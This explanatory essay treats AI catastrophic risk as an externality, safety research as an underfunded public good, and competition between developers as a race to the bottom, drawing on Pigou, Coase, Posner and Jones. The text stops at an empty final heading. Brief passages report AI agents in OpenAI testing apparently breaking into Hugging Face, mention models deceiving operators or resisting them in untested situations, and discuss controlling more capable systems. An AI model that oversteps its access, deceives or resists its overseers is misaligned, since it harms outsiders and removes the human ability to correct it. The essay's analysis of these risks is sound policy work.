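# AI risk as an externality, safety as a public good, and the race to the bottom

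## The economic ideas behind the argument

People who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) often describe the risk in terms borrowed from economics. The risk is an externality because a company that builds a dangerous system collects the profit but leaves most of the danger to everyone else. The company therefore takes more risk than the public would choose. Safety research is a public good because it helps even people who paid nothing towards it, and as a result too few pay. In a race to the bottom, companies drop precautions they would otherwise have kept because they fear losing to a rival. Economists and lawyers used these terms long before anyone applied them to AI.

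Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that an AI system causes harm on the scale of mass death, up to human extinction, either because somebody misuses it or because its makers lose control of it. AGI, short for artificial general intelligence, is an AI system that can do nearly all human intellectual work at least as well as people can, though writers draw that line in different places. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do at present.

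### A factory, a tax and a bargain

An externality is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people who did not choose it and that the actor does not bear or receive. The standard example, factory smoke, goes back to the Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou. In *The Economics of Welfare*, first published in 1920, he listed what smoke costs a large town: damaged buildings and vegetables, bills for washing clothes and cleaning rooms, and extra artificial light. The factory owner does not pay these costs. Pigou distinguished an investment's private net product, which is what the investor gets, from its social net product, which is what everybody gets in total. Investors consider only the private product, so they put too much money into activities where it exceeds the social product, even without malice or stupidity.

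Suppose a factory can run up to six batches a day. The first earns its owner $60, the second $50, and so on down to $10 for the sixth, while the smoke from each batch costs the neighbours $35. An owner who ignores the smoke runs all six. He earns $210, the neighbours lose $210, and the town as a whole gains nothing. If the government taxes him $35 a batch, he stops after three, because the fourth would earn him only $30. Those three batches earn $150 before tax and do $105 of damage, which leaves the town $45 better off.

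Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, meaning a tax equal to the harm that one more unit of an activity does to others. It internalises the cost, in that it makes the actor bear a cost that would otherwise fall on others. Three batches' worth of smoke still goes up the chimney, because those batches do more good than harm. To set the tax, however, the government has to know the figure of $35, and there is no agreed figure for a catastrophe that has never happened.

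Pigou's examples of such taxes were duties on alcohol, petrol and motor cars. He thought the state had to step in because the person harmed is not a party to the contract, so the two sides cannot repair the damage by rewriting it. This raises the question of why that person could not be made a party.

In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase objected to the way Pigou's followers described externalities. They asked how to restrain a factory whose smoke harms its neighbours. Coase pointed out that stopping the smoke would also harm the factory's owner, and he thought the task was to avoid the more serious of the two harms.

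His main example concerns a cattle-raiser whose animals stray onto a farmer's land and trample the crop. Crops sell at $1 a ton, and adding a third steer destroys three more tons. If the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for damage, the third steer costs him $3. If it doesn't, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to give up the steer, so keeping it means forgoing that $3. Either way, he keeps the steer only if it is worth more than $3 to him after his other costs. The law determines who pays whom but doesn't change the size of the herd. The same reasoning applies to the smoky town. The neighbours would pay up to $35 to prevent each of the last three batches, and the owner would give them up for anything above $30, $20 and $10 respectively, so output falls to three batches without any tax.

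Later economists named this result the Coase theorem. According to *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* (Medema, 2020), Coase did not set out to offer a theorem and used the costless bargain as little more than a "convenient fiction" for showing what was wrong with Pigou's approach. The theorem's reputation as an argument for leaving markets alone reflects a poor reading of Coase's article, the second half of which is about the costs of bargaining. Somebody has to find the other parties, tell them what is on offer, haggle, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. When those steps cost more than the bargain would gain, no bargain takes place, and the legal starting point matters a great deal.

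The first factor that raises those costs is the number of victims. If 3,500 households share the $35 of damage from a batch, each loses one cent, and no household will organise a negotiation over a cent. Larger losses would not solve the problem, because clean air reaches households whether or not they paid for it, so each would do best to let its neighbours pay. Coase conceded much of this. He thought government regulation was particularly likely to improve matters when a great many people are affected, as is normally the case with smoke, but he warned that officials are fallible and answer to political pressure, and that regulation sometimes costs more than the harm it prevents.

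Coase does not discuss victims who have yet to be born, but they cannot take part in the steps he lists for making a bargain. Nobody can find them, inform them or negotiate with them, and they cannot pay or sign a contract. A government or a trustee could bargain for them, but it would then decide what their safety is worth, and the appeal of bargaining was that the people affected would decide that for themselves. A risk of human extinction affects every living person and everyone who might have lived later, so it combines the difficulty of bargaining with very many people and the difficulty of bargaining with the unborn.

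### Public goods and free-riding

Clean air is a public good because one person can use it without leaving less for others, and nobody can easily be shut out of it. Economists call these properties non-rivalry and non-excludability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* illustrates them with everyday examples. If Bob eats a grain of rice, Sally cannot eat it, but both can enjoy the same Bruckner symphony. If Bob pays for a streetlight, he cannot stop Sally from walking home by it. National defence has both properties. A film in a cinema is non-rival but excludable, since the cinema can turn people away at the door. Fish in the sea are non-excludable but rival, since anyone can catch them but each fish caught leaves fewer for others.

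Whether something is a public good can change with technology and law. Radio broadcasts were a public good until engineers found ways to keep non-payers from listening. A scientific idea is a public good unless a patent or secrecy restricts its use. Pigou listed investments that benefit people whom the investor cannot charge, including lighthouses and smoke prevention, and he considered scientific research and improvements to industrial processes the most important case.

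Paul Samuelson's 1954 paper supplied non-rivalry, one of the two properties that define a public good. Richard Musgrave first used both properties together as a definition in 1969, according to Desmarais-Tremblay's *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods*. Textbooks usually credit the two-property definition to Samuelson.

In a long 1939 footnote, Musgrave also gave the first clear account in English of free-riding, which is enjoying a public good while leaving others to pay for it. When many people share the cost of a service, one person who cuts his contribution saves money without noticeably reducing the service he receives. If everyone reasons this way, the service shrinks. James Buchanan brought the term "free rider" into public finance in 1964, and a year later Mancur Olson extended the argument to collective action in general.

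People may not always free-ride in practice. Musgrave assumed selfishness for the sake of argument but, as Desmarais-Tremblay points out, thought it as unrealistic to assume that people are purely selfish as to assume that they are purely altruistic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, experiments on public goods have also challenged the standard analysis to some extent. It seems safest to treat free-riding as a strong temptation, one that grows when money is at stake and no one is watching.

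### Two games that look alike

Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives the free-rider problem an exact form. In the encyclopedia's example, Bob and Sally are each willing to pay up to 100 for a radio station that costs 150. Together they value it at 200, so they ought to build it. If both contribute, each pays 75 and comes out 25 ahead. If only one contributes, that person pays the full 150 for something worth 100 to them, and the other listens for free. Bob's result comes first in each cell of the table.

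| | Sally contributes | Sally withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **Bob contributes** | 25, 25 | −50, 100 |
| **Bob withholds** | 100, −50 | 0, 0 |

If Sally contributes, Bob gets 25 by contributing and 100 by withholding. If she withholds, he loses 50 by contributing and breaks even by withholding. So he withholds either way. Sally faces the same choice, so the station never gets built, and both end up with 0 when they could have had 25. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

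Promises do not help here, at least if the two meet only once. Even if Sally promises to contribute and Bob believes her, his best reply is still to withhold, and her honesty makes withholding more profitable. A penalty does help. Either of them can gain at most 75 by withholding (the gap between 100 and 25), so a fine of 80 that an outside authority reliably collects makes contributing the better choice in every case. Both then contribute, and neither has to pay the fine.

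A small change to the story produces a different game. In this illustrative variant, which is not from the encyclopedia, the station needs a transmitter and a mast. Bob can build the transmitter and Sally the mast, at a cost of 75 each, and each part is useless without the other.

| | Sally contributes | Sally withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **Bob contributes** | 25, 25 | −75, 0 |
| **Bob withholds** | 0, −75 | 0, 0 |

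Now neither player gains by cheating a partner who contributes. If Sally builds her mast, Bob gets 25 by building and 0 by holding back, so he builds. If she does not, he would lose 75 by building, so he holds back. This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, in which each player prefers to cooperate provided the other does. Everyone building and nobody building are both stable outcomes.

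Bob will build without the threat of a fine if he is confident enough that Sally will build too. If he puts the chance of that at *p*, the payoffs in the table make building worth 25*p* − 75(1 − *p*) to him on average, which is above zero only when *p* is more than three quarters. At 70 per cent he holds back, even though the outcome he most wants is for both of them to build. Trust can therefore fail between two people who both mean well. But it is easier to provide than enforcement, because Sally need only let Bob watch the mast going up. The same openness would achieve nothing in the prisoner's dilemma, where Bob would only learn from seeing Sally contribute that he could safely cheat.

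### Where "race to the bottom" comes from

A race to the bottom is competition in which each party lowers its standards because its rivals might, until all are worse off. The term originally described American states competing for company charters. A company in the United States can get its charter, the legal document that creates it, from a state where it does little or no business, and that state's law then governs relations between its managers and shareholders. States collect fees for charters, so a state that wants more fees can offer rules that are more favorable to managers.

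In 1933, Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that the states had entered a race of "laxity" in their corporate law. He was dissenting in *Louis K. Liggett Co. v. Lee*, a case about a Florida tax on chain stores. The law professor William Cary revived the charge in a 1974 *Yale Law Journal* article, *Federalism and Corporate Law*, and his argument has been associated with the phrase "race to the bottom" ever since. Cary found that 606 of the 1,505 companies on the New York Stock Exchange in January 1973, or 40 per cent, had incorporated in Delaware. He argued that Delaware depended on the revenue and had therefore written its law to suit managers, often at shareholders' expense. Scholars still dispute whether he was right, and some doubt that the states compete much at all.

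The structure of Cary's argument has been applied beyond Delaware. A strict state loses charter fees and protects hardly anyone, because the companies it meant to restrain take out charters elsewhere. More generally, a competitor that restrains itself alone is worse off and does little for the people its restraint should help. Cary therefore asked Congress for federal standards instead of asking Delaware to behave better. Such standards are an example of a common rule, which is a limit or standard that binds every competitor at once.

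The phrase "race to the bottom" can describe either of two games. States that would loosen their rules whatever the others did are in a prisoner's dilemma, and only something like an act of Congress will stop them. States that would gladly keep strict rules if they could count on their neighbours to do the same are in an assurance game, and a credible exchange of promises might be enough. The two games look much the same from outside because everyone's standards fall in both, so anyone who says that AI developers are in a race to the bottom still has to specify which game they are playing.

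A race, an externality and an underfunded public good are different problems, though writers on AI often move from one to another within a paragraph. An externality requires only one actor and a victim, so a lone AI developer with no competitors would still be risking other people's lives. A public good is underfunded when people who would all benefit from it pay too little for it, even if none of them is doing anything dangerous. A race requires rivals, and the rivals may be the main losers. If every frontier developer merged into a single company, the race between them would end. The merged company would have somewhat more reason to fund safety research, since it would no longer be giving the results to competitors, but the public would still bear most of the risk.

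## Catastrophic risk as a cost that falls on others

The externality argument about catastrophe owes a lot to Richard Posner's *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), which hardly discussed AI. Posner, an American appeals judge and law professor, wrote the book to persuade governments to apply ordinary cost-benefit analysis to disasters that could end civilisation. According to Parson's review, *The Big One* (2007), the book concentrated on asteroid strikes, particle accelerator accidents, climate change and bioterrorism. Posner set superintelligent machines aside because he thought they were decades of scientific progress away from being a real threat.

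### The collider's missing bill

Posner returned to the accelerator in a chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). In 2000 Brookhaven National Laboratory started up an accelerator that collides heavy atomic nuclei. In theory, there was a remote chance that a collision would produce a "strangelet", a speck of matter that converts whatever it touches into more of itself, until the Earth is a ball about a hundred metres across. The laboratory's director asked a committee of physicists to assess the risk. They judged it slight but did not weigh it against the value of the research.

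Posner did a cost-benefit analysis of a particle collider, using numbers he admitted were guesses. The machine cost $600 million to build and $130 million a year to run, and he assumed its results were worth $250 million a year. That leaves a surplus of $120 million a year, which over ten years is twice the construction cost. He then put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion, which he called extremely conservative, and the chance of a strangelet disaster at 1 in 10 million a year, for an expected cost of $60 million a year. This halves the surplus, so ten years of it would only just repay the construction cost. Once interest is counted, the project fails Posner's test because of a cost that appeared nowhere in the laboratory's budget. Everyone on Earth bore that cost, and they had no way to charge the laboratory for it. Pigou's smoky factory also imposed a cost on its neighbours,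 though theirs was actual harm rather than a chance of it.

Whether the benefits exceed the costs depends heavily on a probability that nobody knows. One of the committee's upper limits is about 1 in 5 million a year, which would raise the expected cost to $120 million and wipe out the surplus. Another group of physicists put the limit at roughly 1 in 500 million, which would make the cost only $1.2 million. Parson agreed with Posner that all four risks deserved more attention, but thought that Posner's general method was thin and unevenly applied, and that the persuasive parts of the book were arguments specific to each risk. His criticism seems right, and AI makes the problem worse because there is no theory of AI comparable to the physics the committee could use. But a laboratory that does not pay for the risk has too little reason to reduce it, whichever estimate is correct.

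The same 2008 volume contains a chapter on AI by Eliezer Yudkowsky, of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He worried mainly that developers might make mistakes, either by misunderstanding how their own code works or by successfully building the wrong thing. He argued that people need not be evil or even unusually stupid to cause a huge catastrophe. Pigou took a similar view of factory owners, but his owner knows about the smoke and leaves it out of his accounts, while Yudkowsky's programmer is unaware of the danger. Yudkowsky added that getting most developers to behave well is enough only if a single careless one cannot cause a global catastrophe. If one can, a single company's decision puts the whole world at risk.

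### A worked example

Suppose an AI company could release a new model now or spend some months on further safety tests. Releasing it now earns the company an extra $10 billion and raises the chance of a disaster costing $100 trillion by 0.1 percentage points. These numbers are invented for illustration. The damage is somewhat less than the world economy produces in a year, so it is enormous but well short of extinction.

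The expected cost of releasing early is one thousandth of $100 trillion, or $100 billion. If the company's $10 billion gain is the only benefit, the world has an expected net loss of $90 billion. But the company counts only its own losses. If it is worth $1 trillion, it cannot lose more than that, because a court could award larger damages but could not collect them. Its expected loss is one thousandth of $1 trillion, or $1 billion, so it expects a net gain of $9 billion and releases the model.

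Releasing early brings a gain *B* but adds a chance *p* of a disaster with loss *L*. It is worthwhile as long as *pL* is smaller than *B*, so the highest acceptable added risk is *B*/*L*. For the company this is $10 billion divided by $1 trillion, or 1 per cent. For society it is $10 billion divided by $100 trillion, or 0.01 per cent. If the added risk is between those two figures, the company gains from a release that makes the world worse off.

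A worse disaster does not make the company more careful, because the company still has only $1 trillion to lose. If the loss is Posner's $600 trillion, society would accept a risk of only about 1 in 60,000, but the company would still accept 1 per cent. A smaller disaster narrows the gap, but even at $10 trillion society would accept only 0.1 per cent, a tenth of what the company would accept.

Because the externality argument also applies to catastrophes, some advocates of AI safety have urged their colleagues to lead with it. Someone who finds talk of extinction far-fetched may still accept that a company will underinvest in preventing harm to other people, as chemical companies did when they polluted rivers. The advocates also expected the argument to appeal to left-leaning students, economists and competition lawyers. Others worried that presenting AI risk as a failure of capitalism would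 tie AI safety to one side of politics.

Outsiders already bear smaller costs of this kind. OpenAI itself says that AI agents it was testing in July 2026 probably carried out a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Hugging Face had to deal with the consequences.

The argument gives a reason to expect companies to accept too much risk, but its few assumptions give no reason to think the risk is large. If releasing early added only one in a million to the chance of the $100 trillion disaster, the expected cost would be $100 million, and the $10 billion gain would be worth it to society. Showing that AI companies should slow down still requires evidence about *p*.

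### Other countries and later generations

A government could in principle make the company count the whole loss, but most of the loss may fall outside its borders. Suppose the company's home country keeps the full $10 billion and would suffer a quarter of the damage. It counts a loss of $25 trillion and accepts a risk of up to 0.04 per cent, four times the limit for the world as a whole. A country that would suffer only a hundredth of the damage counts a loss of $1 trillion and accepts a risk of up to 1 per cent, the same as the company.

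Posner asked why governments had prepared so little for the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. He suggested that smaller and poorer countries may leave precautions to larger and richer ones, which may then hold back to avoid rewarding free-riding. Politicians also have short careers. A disaster with a 1 per cent chance each year has slightly less than a 10 per cent chance of happening within ten years, so an official who ignores the risk will probably leave office before the disaster happens.

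The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2013 article *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* defines an existential catastrophe as one that wipes out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently destroys much of its potential. Bostrom argues that reducing this risk benefits people in every country and every later generation, so whoever pays for it receives only a small part of the benefit. Government has also used this argument. In a speech that the Australian Treasury published in May 2026, the minister Andrew Leigh named intergenerational externalities and global public goods among the reasons why existing institutions are likely to underinvest in reducing the risk of extinction.

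How much later generations add to the total cost depends on the discount rate, the percentage by which economists reduce a cost for each year it lies in the future. A cost of $1 a year for ever has a present value of $1 divided by that rate, which is $25 at 4 per cent and $100 at 1 per cent. Posner notes that discounting at 4 per cent therefore gives the same total as counting the next 25 years in full and ignoring everything afterwards, while discounting at 1 per cent is equivalent to counting a full century.

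In the worked example, the $100 trillion could represent a disaster that costs the world $4 trillion a year forever, discounted at 4 per cent. At 1 per cent, the same disaster costs $400 trillion, and society's limit falls from 0.01 per cent to 0.0025 per cent. The limit falls only because the lower rate gives more weight to people who are not yet alive. Posner thought that most people have some regard for human welfare even centuries from now, in which case 1 per cent may still be too high.

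### The developers would die too

Critics of the externality argument point out that a disaster that kills everyone also kills the people who caused it. Developers presumably want to live, so they already bear part of the cost, and a rational developer who understood the danger would not want to race towards it.

The premise is true, but the company's staff would bear only a tiny share of the loss. Economists estimate what people's lives are worth to them from what they will pay to avoid small risks. Someone who would pay $70 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying values his life at $7 million, which Posner reports as the median estimate for an American worker in the prime of life. Suppose the disaster would kill all 10,000 of the company's staff, and the company values each of their lives at $7 million. Adding this $70 billion to the $1 trillion it stands to lose lowers its limit from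 1 per cent to about 0.93 per cent. Society's limit is 0.01 per cent even before counting the deaths.

An individual is in much the same position. If a life is valued at $7 million, a 0.1 per cent chance of death is equivalent to losing $7,000, so an executive who expected to make more than that from an early release would gain on balance. The $7 million estimate comes mostly from studies of risks ten to a hundred times smaller, and most people would probably want much more than $7,000 to accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of death. But an executive with a large shareholding might also expect to make much more. He bears the danger to himself and his family, along with whatever he feels for other people, but he can leave out of his calculation roughly eight billion other lives and everyone who would have been born after them.

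The objection also doesn't apply to disasters that harm only people outside the developer. A cyberattack that shuts down hospitals in another country could kill a great many people without harming anyone at the company whose model made it possible.

Developers who believe that the risk is high have a selfish reason to avoid it. Very few people would take a 20 per cent chance of dying in exchange for a larger fortune, and the rest do not need a tax to stop them. If a company goes ahead with something that dangerous, indifference to other people's losses is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Its leaders may have misjudged the risk, or they may believe that a rival will go ahead anyway, so that holding back would not even save their own lives. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) warned of this kind of rivalry, an AI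 arms race that the competitor most willing to give up safety for speed might win. Later models try to separate the effect of that rivalry from the effect of the externality.

### The benefits spill over as well

The more damaging objection is that developers also fail to capture most of the benefit they create, and may therefore create too little of it. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, William Nordhaus (2004) estimated how much of the gain from new technology went to the firms that introduced it between 1948 and 2001. He found that they kept a "minuscule fraction" and that most of the benefit went to consumers. The firms' share was about 2.2 per cent, according to *Who Gains from Innovation?*, the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the paper. Innovators capture around 7 per cent of the gain at first, but their share shrinks over time.

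If the company in the example keeps 2 per cent of the benefit it creates, its $10 billion share implies a total benefit of $500 billion. The expected cost of the disaster is still $100 billion, so society gains $400 billion on average from the early release. This reverses the earlier answer, and the company was right to go ahead even though it ignored the $490 billion of benefit to others.

| Who decides | Gain counted | Loss counted | Highest added risk accepted |
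|---|---|---|---|
| The company | $10 billion | $1 trillion | 1% |
| Society, without spillovers | $10 billion | $100 trillion | 0.01% |
| Society, with spillovers | $500 billion | $100 trillion | 0.5% |
| Society, with spillovers and Posner's price for extinction | $500 billion | $600 trillion | about 0.08% |

In the third row the company is still too bold, since it would accept twice as much risk as society would. The two limits would be equal if the disaster cost $50 trillion. If it cost less, the company would be too cautious, and an economist looking only at these numbers would want the government to speed up the release. In the last row the early release is a mistake again, because the added risk of 0.1 per cent is above society's limit. For ordinary accidents, the spillover benefits may well outweigh the spillover harm. The case for restraint is much stronger for disasters near the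 top of the scale, so advocates who drop extinction from the argument weaken it.

It matters a great deal whether 2 per cent is the right share for AI. According to Econlib (2004), an economics website, Nordhaus's result is not very startling, since corporate profits were only 10 to 15 per cent of national output and much of that was a return on ordinary plant and equipment, but the number should probably not be treated as fixed. It is also an average for American business over half a century. In the example, the early release stops being worthwhile for society once the company keeps more than 10 per cent of the benefit, because the total benefit is then below $100 billion. An AI company with few competitors might keep that much. However, investors have overestimated the share companies can keep before. According to NBER, Nordhaus calculated that the rise in the value of "new economy" companies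 between 1995 and 2000 was roughly what one would expect if they could keep 90 per cent of the gains they produced.

A more serious problem is that part of the $10 billion may only be money shifted from competitors. Suppose $8 billion comes from customers who would otherwise have bought a nearly identical model from a competitor. The competitor loses what the company gains, so only the other $2 billion reflects something new. If that is 2 per cent of the benefit, the total benefit is $100 billion, which equals the expected cost of the disaster. A company's profit is therefore a poorer measure of what the public gains when more of it depends on being first.

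When a company waits, the public loses the use of one model for a few months, not the whole value of the technology. In the example, the company has to produce $500 billion of benefit in that time, about half of one per cent of a year's world output, which is a lot to expect from having a single model slightly sooner. Some of the loss would still be permanent, since a patient who dies during the delay gets nothing from a drug discovered after it. The public gains from the delay only if the company uses the time to make the model safer.

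## Safety research as an underfunded public good

A company that delays a release to make its model safer relies on research to know how. Once somebody publishes a way to detect, say, that a model is deceiving its operators, every developer can use it, so the published method is a public good, like clean air. But *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) points out that the computing power, research money and skilled people needed to develop such methods are all rival and excludable. Whoever pays for them cannot charge most of the people who benefit.

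### Five developers and one programme

Suppose a safety research programme costs $10 million and is worth $4 million to each of five developers. Together they value it at $20 million, but a developer that funded it alone would spend $10 million to get $4 million, so none of them does. If they split the cost equally, each would pay $2 million for research worth $4 million to it.

Suppose a safety programme costs 10 and is worth 4 to each of five developers. Whether they manage to split the cost depends partly on whether a smaller programme would still be useful. If half the money buys half the benefit, each unit a developer contributes returns 0.4 to it and 1.6 in total to the other four. Each developer does best by contributing nothing, whatever the others do, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. If the programme is instead useless until the full 10 is paid, and four developers have already put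 in 2 each, the fifth gets a benefit of 4 for its 2, so it pays. This is closer to an assurance game, and a pledge that binds each developer only if the others sign might be enough to fund the programme. Some temptation to free-ride remains, because three developers could cover the cost at about 3.3 each and still gain. Each of the five therefore has a reason to hold out in the hope of being one of the two that pay nothing.

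The example also leaves out everyone who isn't a developer. Suppose a larger programme costs 30 and is worth 4 to each developer and 1,000 to the public. The five developers would turn it down even if they merged into one company, because it is worth only 20 to them.

Andrew Leigh's lecture, which the Australian Treasury published, describes the same problem with two quantities. The chance of extinction rises with the stock of dangerous capability, such as more powerful and more autonomous models. It falls with defensive capacity, which includes alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), testing, monitoring and institutions willing to slow a release. Spending on capability brings profit or strategic advantage to the spender, while much of the benefit of defensive spending goes to rivals and later generations. Leigh concludes that markets produce the wrong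 mix of innovation rather than too much of it. He doubts that governments will correct this unprompted, because each can hope that another will pay, and because successful precautions leave no visible result to show voters.

### Who benefits from which work

This argument applies to some safety work much more than to the rest. Getting a chatbot to do what its user asks is largely a private good, since the developer can sell the improvement. Records of accidents and near misses can be a club good, like a film in a cinema. Developers could share these records among themselves and shut out any company that contributed none, which would give each of them a reason to contribute.

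Methods for controlling a system more capable than its overseers are much closer to a pure public good. If such a method prevents a catastrophe, people who have never used the developer's products benefit almost as much as its customers. A developer or a government can still keep the method secret. Blomquist and colleagues distinguish the tools, which a country may withhold for military or commercial advantage, from the safety they produce, which nobody can confine to one country.

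### Sum, best effort and weakest link

Public goods also differ in how people's contributions combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer set out the main cases in 1983, and Scott Barrett applied them to global problems in his 2007 book *Why Cooperate?* Sometimes only the total matters, as with cuts in pollution. Sometimes only the best effort matters, as with deflecting an asteroid, where one successful mission protects everybody. And sometimes the smallest contribution determines the result, as on an island Hirshleifer imagined, where each landowner builds one stretch of the sea wall and the flood comes in wherever the wall is lowest.

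Suppose five developers put 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 units of effort into safety. The table shows the level of safety under each rule and how much one more unit of effort would add.

| | Sum | Best effort | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efforts of 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 | 25 | 8 | 2 |
| One more unit from the most careful developer | 26 | 9 | 2 |
| One more unit from the least careful developer | 26 | 8 | 3 |

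Under the sum rule, it doesn't matter who does the extra work, so a funder should choose whoever can do it most cheaply. Under the best-effort rule, a funder should back the team most likely to succeed, or a few teams trying different approaches, because small contributions scattered elsewhere achieve nothing. One party may even pay for everything. If the programme in the earlier example were worth 12 to one developer, that developer would fund it alone and the other four would free-ride. Under the weakest-link rule, the leader achieves nothing by improving its own safety further, and would do better to give its methods to the laggard or help pay for the laggard to use them.

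Blomquist and colleagues find all three kinds of public good in AI safety. Common standards for assessing models need broad participation, as the rules on ozone-destroying chemicals did, because developers may otherwise move to wherever the rules are lightest. Fundamental advances, such as better ways to prove mathematically that software behaves as intended, are best-effort goods. Basic monitoring is a weakest-link good because an unsafe system built anywhere could endanger people everywhere.

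The chance that at least one developer causes a catastrophe grows with the number of developers. If five developers each have a 98 per cent chance of avoiding a catastrophe, and their failures are independent, the chance that all five avoid one is 0.98 to the fifth power, or about 90 per cent. With twenty such developers it is about 67 per cent. This is harsher than the weakest-link rule because every developer adds some risk, but one much less safe developer can still account for most of it. If four of the five are 98 per cent safe and the other is only 80 per cent safe, the overall figure is about 74 per cent. Making the four perfect would raise it to 80 per cent, while bringing the fifth up to their standard would raise it to about 90 per cent.

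A safety method can be a best-effort good before it is discovered and something like a weakest-link good afterwards. Only one laboratory has to discover it, but every developer whose model could cause a catastrophe has to use it, so funding the discovery is not enough.

### What developers and governments spend

There is no agreed total for spending on AI safety, partly because there is no agreed definition of safety work. The most informative recent figure from inside a developer comes from Anthropic, which described its use of computing power in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, safety work took about 6 per cent of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July. The share was about 12 per cent for research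 that AI largely carried out. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic calls these estimates conservative, and some safety research needs people more than computing power. However, the figures cover only one week at one company, and since Anthropic emphasizes its concern for safety, it may well devote more to it than its rivals do.

Some pledges and proposals would give safety a much larger share. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to aligning superintelligent systems (Gan 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). In 2024 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. These shares have different denominators, so subtracting 6 per cent from 33 per cent does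 not give the shortfall.

Public spending on AI safety is small compared with investment in AI. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, received £240 million from the government in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million, according to *AI oversight*, an opinion article in Mint. The equivalent American agency gets $10 million a year. The consultancy McKinsey expects investment in AI infrastructure and models to reach about $769 billion in 2026, according to The Tribune's *AI infrastructure investment seen surging to USD 769 bn in 2026* (2026). McKinsey got that estimate by doubling the figure for the first half of the year. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) puts spending on AI safety and alignment research at close to zero per cent of world output, and tiny even compared with the AI industry's own research spending.

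Whether a small safety research budget is too small depends on how much risk there is and how much of it money can remove.

### How much would be justified?

The Stanford economist Charles Jones has tried to answer this. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, considers a representative person who divides income between consumption and reducing the risk that AI kills everyone. The danger comes once, at the end of a period of about ten years. The person should go on spending until another dollar of consumption is worth as much as the safety it would buy. If *s* is the share of income that goes to safety, this gives

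*s*/(1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. The value of life is measured in years of consumption. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, or roughly 180 times the average American's yearly consumption of $56,000. With a risk of 1 per cent and an effectiveness of only 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 per cent, and *s* is almost the same.

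Jones's full model allows for diminishing returns. In the baseline case, the risk is 1 per cent, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a year's gross domestic product (GDP) would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent. This small reduction justifies the spending because avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head. The baseline gives no weight to people who are not yet born. Adding one future generation of the same size as the present one, with each life worth twice as much, raises the best level of spending to 29.5 per cent of GDP a year.

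Jones also ran the model ten million times with randomly chosen values, including risks between zero and 2 per cent. The best share averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. (The figure above 8 per cent in Leigh's lecture is this average, not Jones's baseline as the lecture states.) The best share was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of runs and zero in 33 per cent.

In some runs the optimal spending is zero, because spending is worthwhile in the model only if the fraction of removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, times the number of years, times the value of removing all of that risk (in years of GDP), exceeds 1. In the baseline the product is roughly 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If the initial risk were 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the product would be 0.3 and the optimal spending would be zero. It would also be zero if a year's GDP would eliminate only a tenth of the removable risk, and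 nobody has measured that fraction. Jones chose the ranges for his simulations, so the 65 per cent is the share of runs in which large spending is optimal under his assumptions, not the probability that large spending is right.

The model also doesn't show that researchers could put such sums to use. It counts anything that lowers the risk at a cost, not only research, and Jones compares the spending with the 4 per cent of GDP that Americans gave up during the Covid-19 pandemic, mostly through reduced economic activity. One per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year (Gilson 2026), which a young research field could hardly absorb quickly. But even if the right figure were a hundred times smaller, it would still be about 300 times the budget of the American testing agency. The case for spending more therefore seems fairly robust to disagreement about the size of the risk, as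 long as the risk is not negligible and research does something to reduce it.

Jones models everyone as a single representative person, which hides the free-rider problem. A real person who gave up 15.8 per cent of her income would lower the risk imperceptibly.

### Doesn't the market already pay for alignment?

Customers pay for a lot of alignment work, because a model that ignores instructions or invents answers is hard to sell. Investors pay for it too. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded in 2024 by former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, has reportedly raised $8 billion (Singh, 2026, *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*). On this view, commerce is already filling the shortage that the public-good argument describes.

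The objection holds for work whose results customers can see, but it is much weaker for failures that have never happened. A customer can tell whether a model followed today's instructions, but not whether it would resist its operators in an untested situation. As Singh notes, testing can reveal failures but cannot prove that none remain. The $8 billion is also not a measure of spending on safety. Safe Superintelligence intends to advance capabilities while keeping safety ahead of them, so the same money pays for both, and the investors presumably hope to own a share of a very powerful product. A government that subsidised alignment in general would mostly be paying companies for work they would have done anyway, so it would do better to fund the parts that no customer will buy.

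### Safety work that speeds up capabilities

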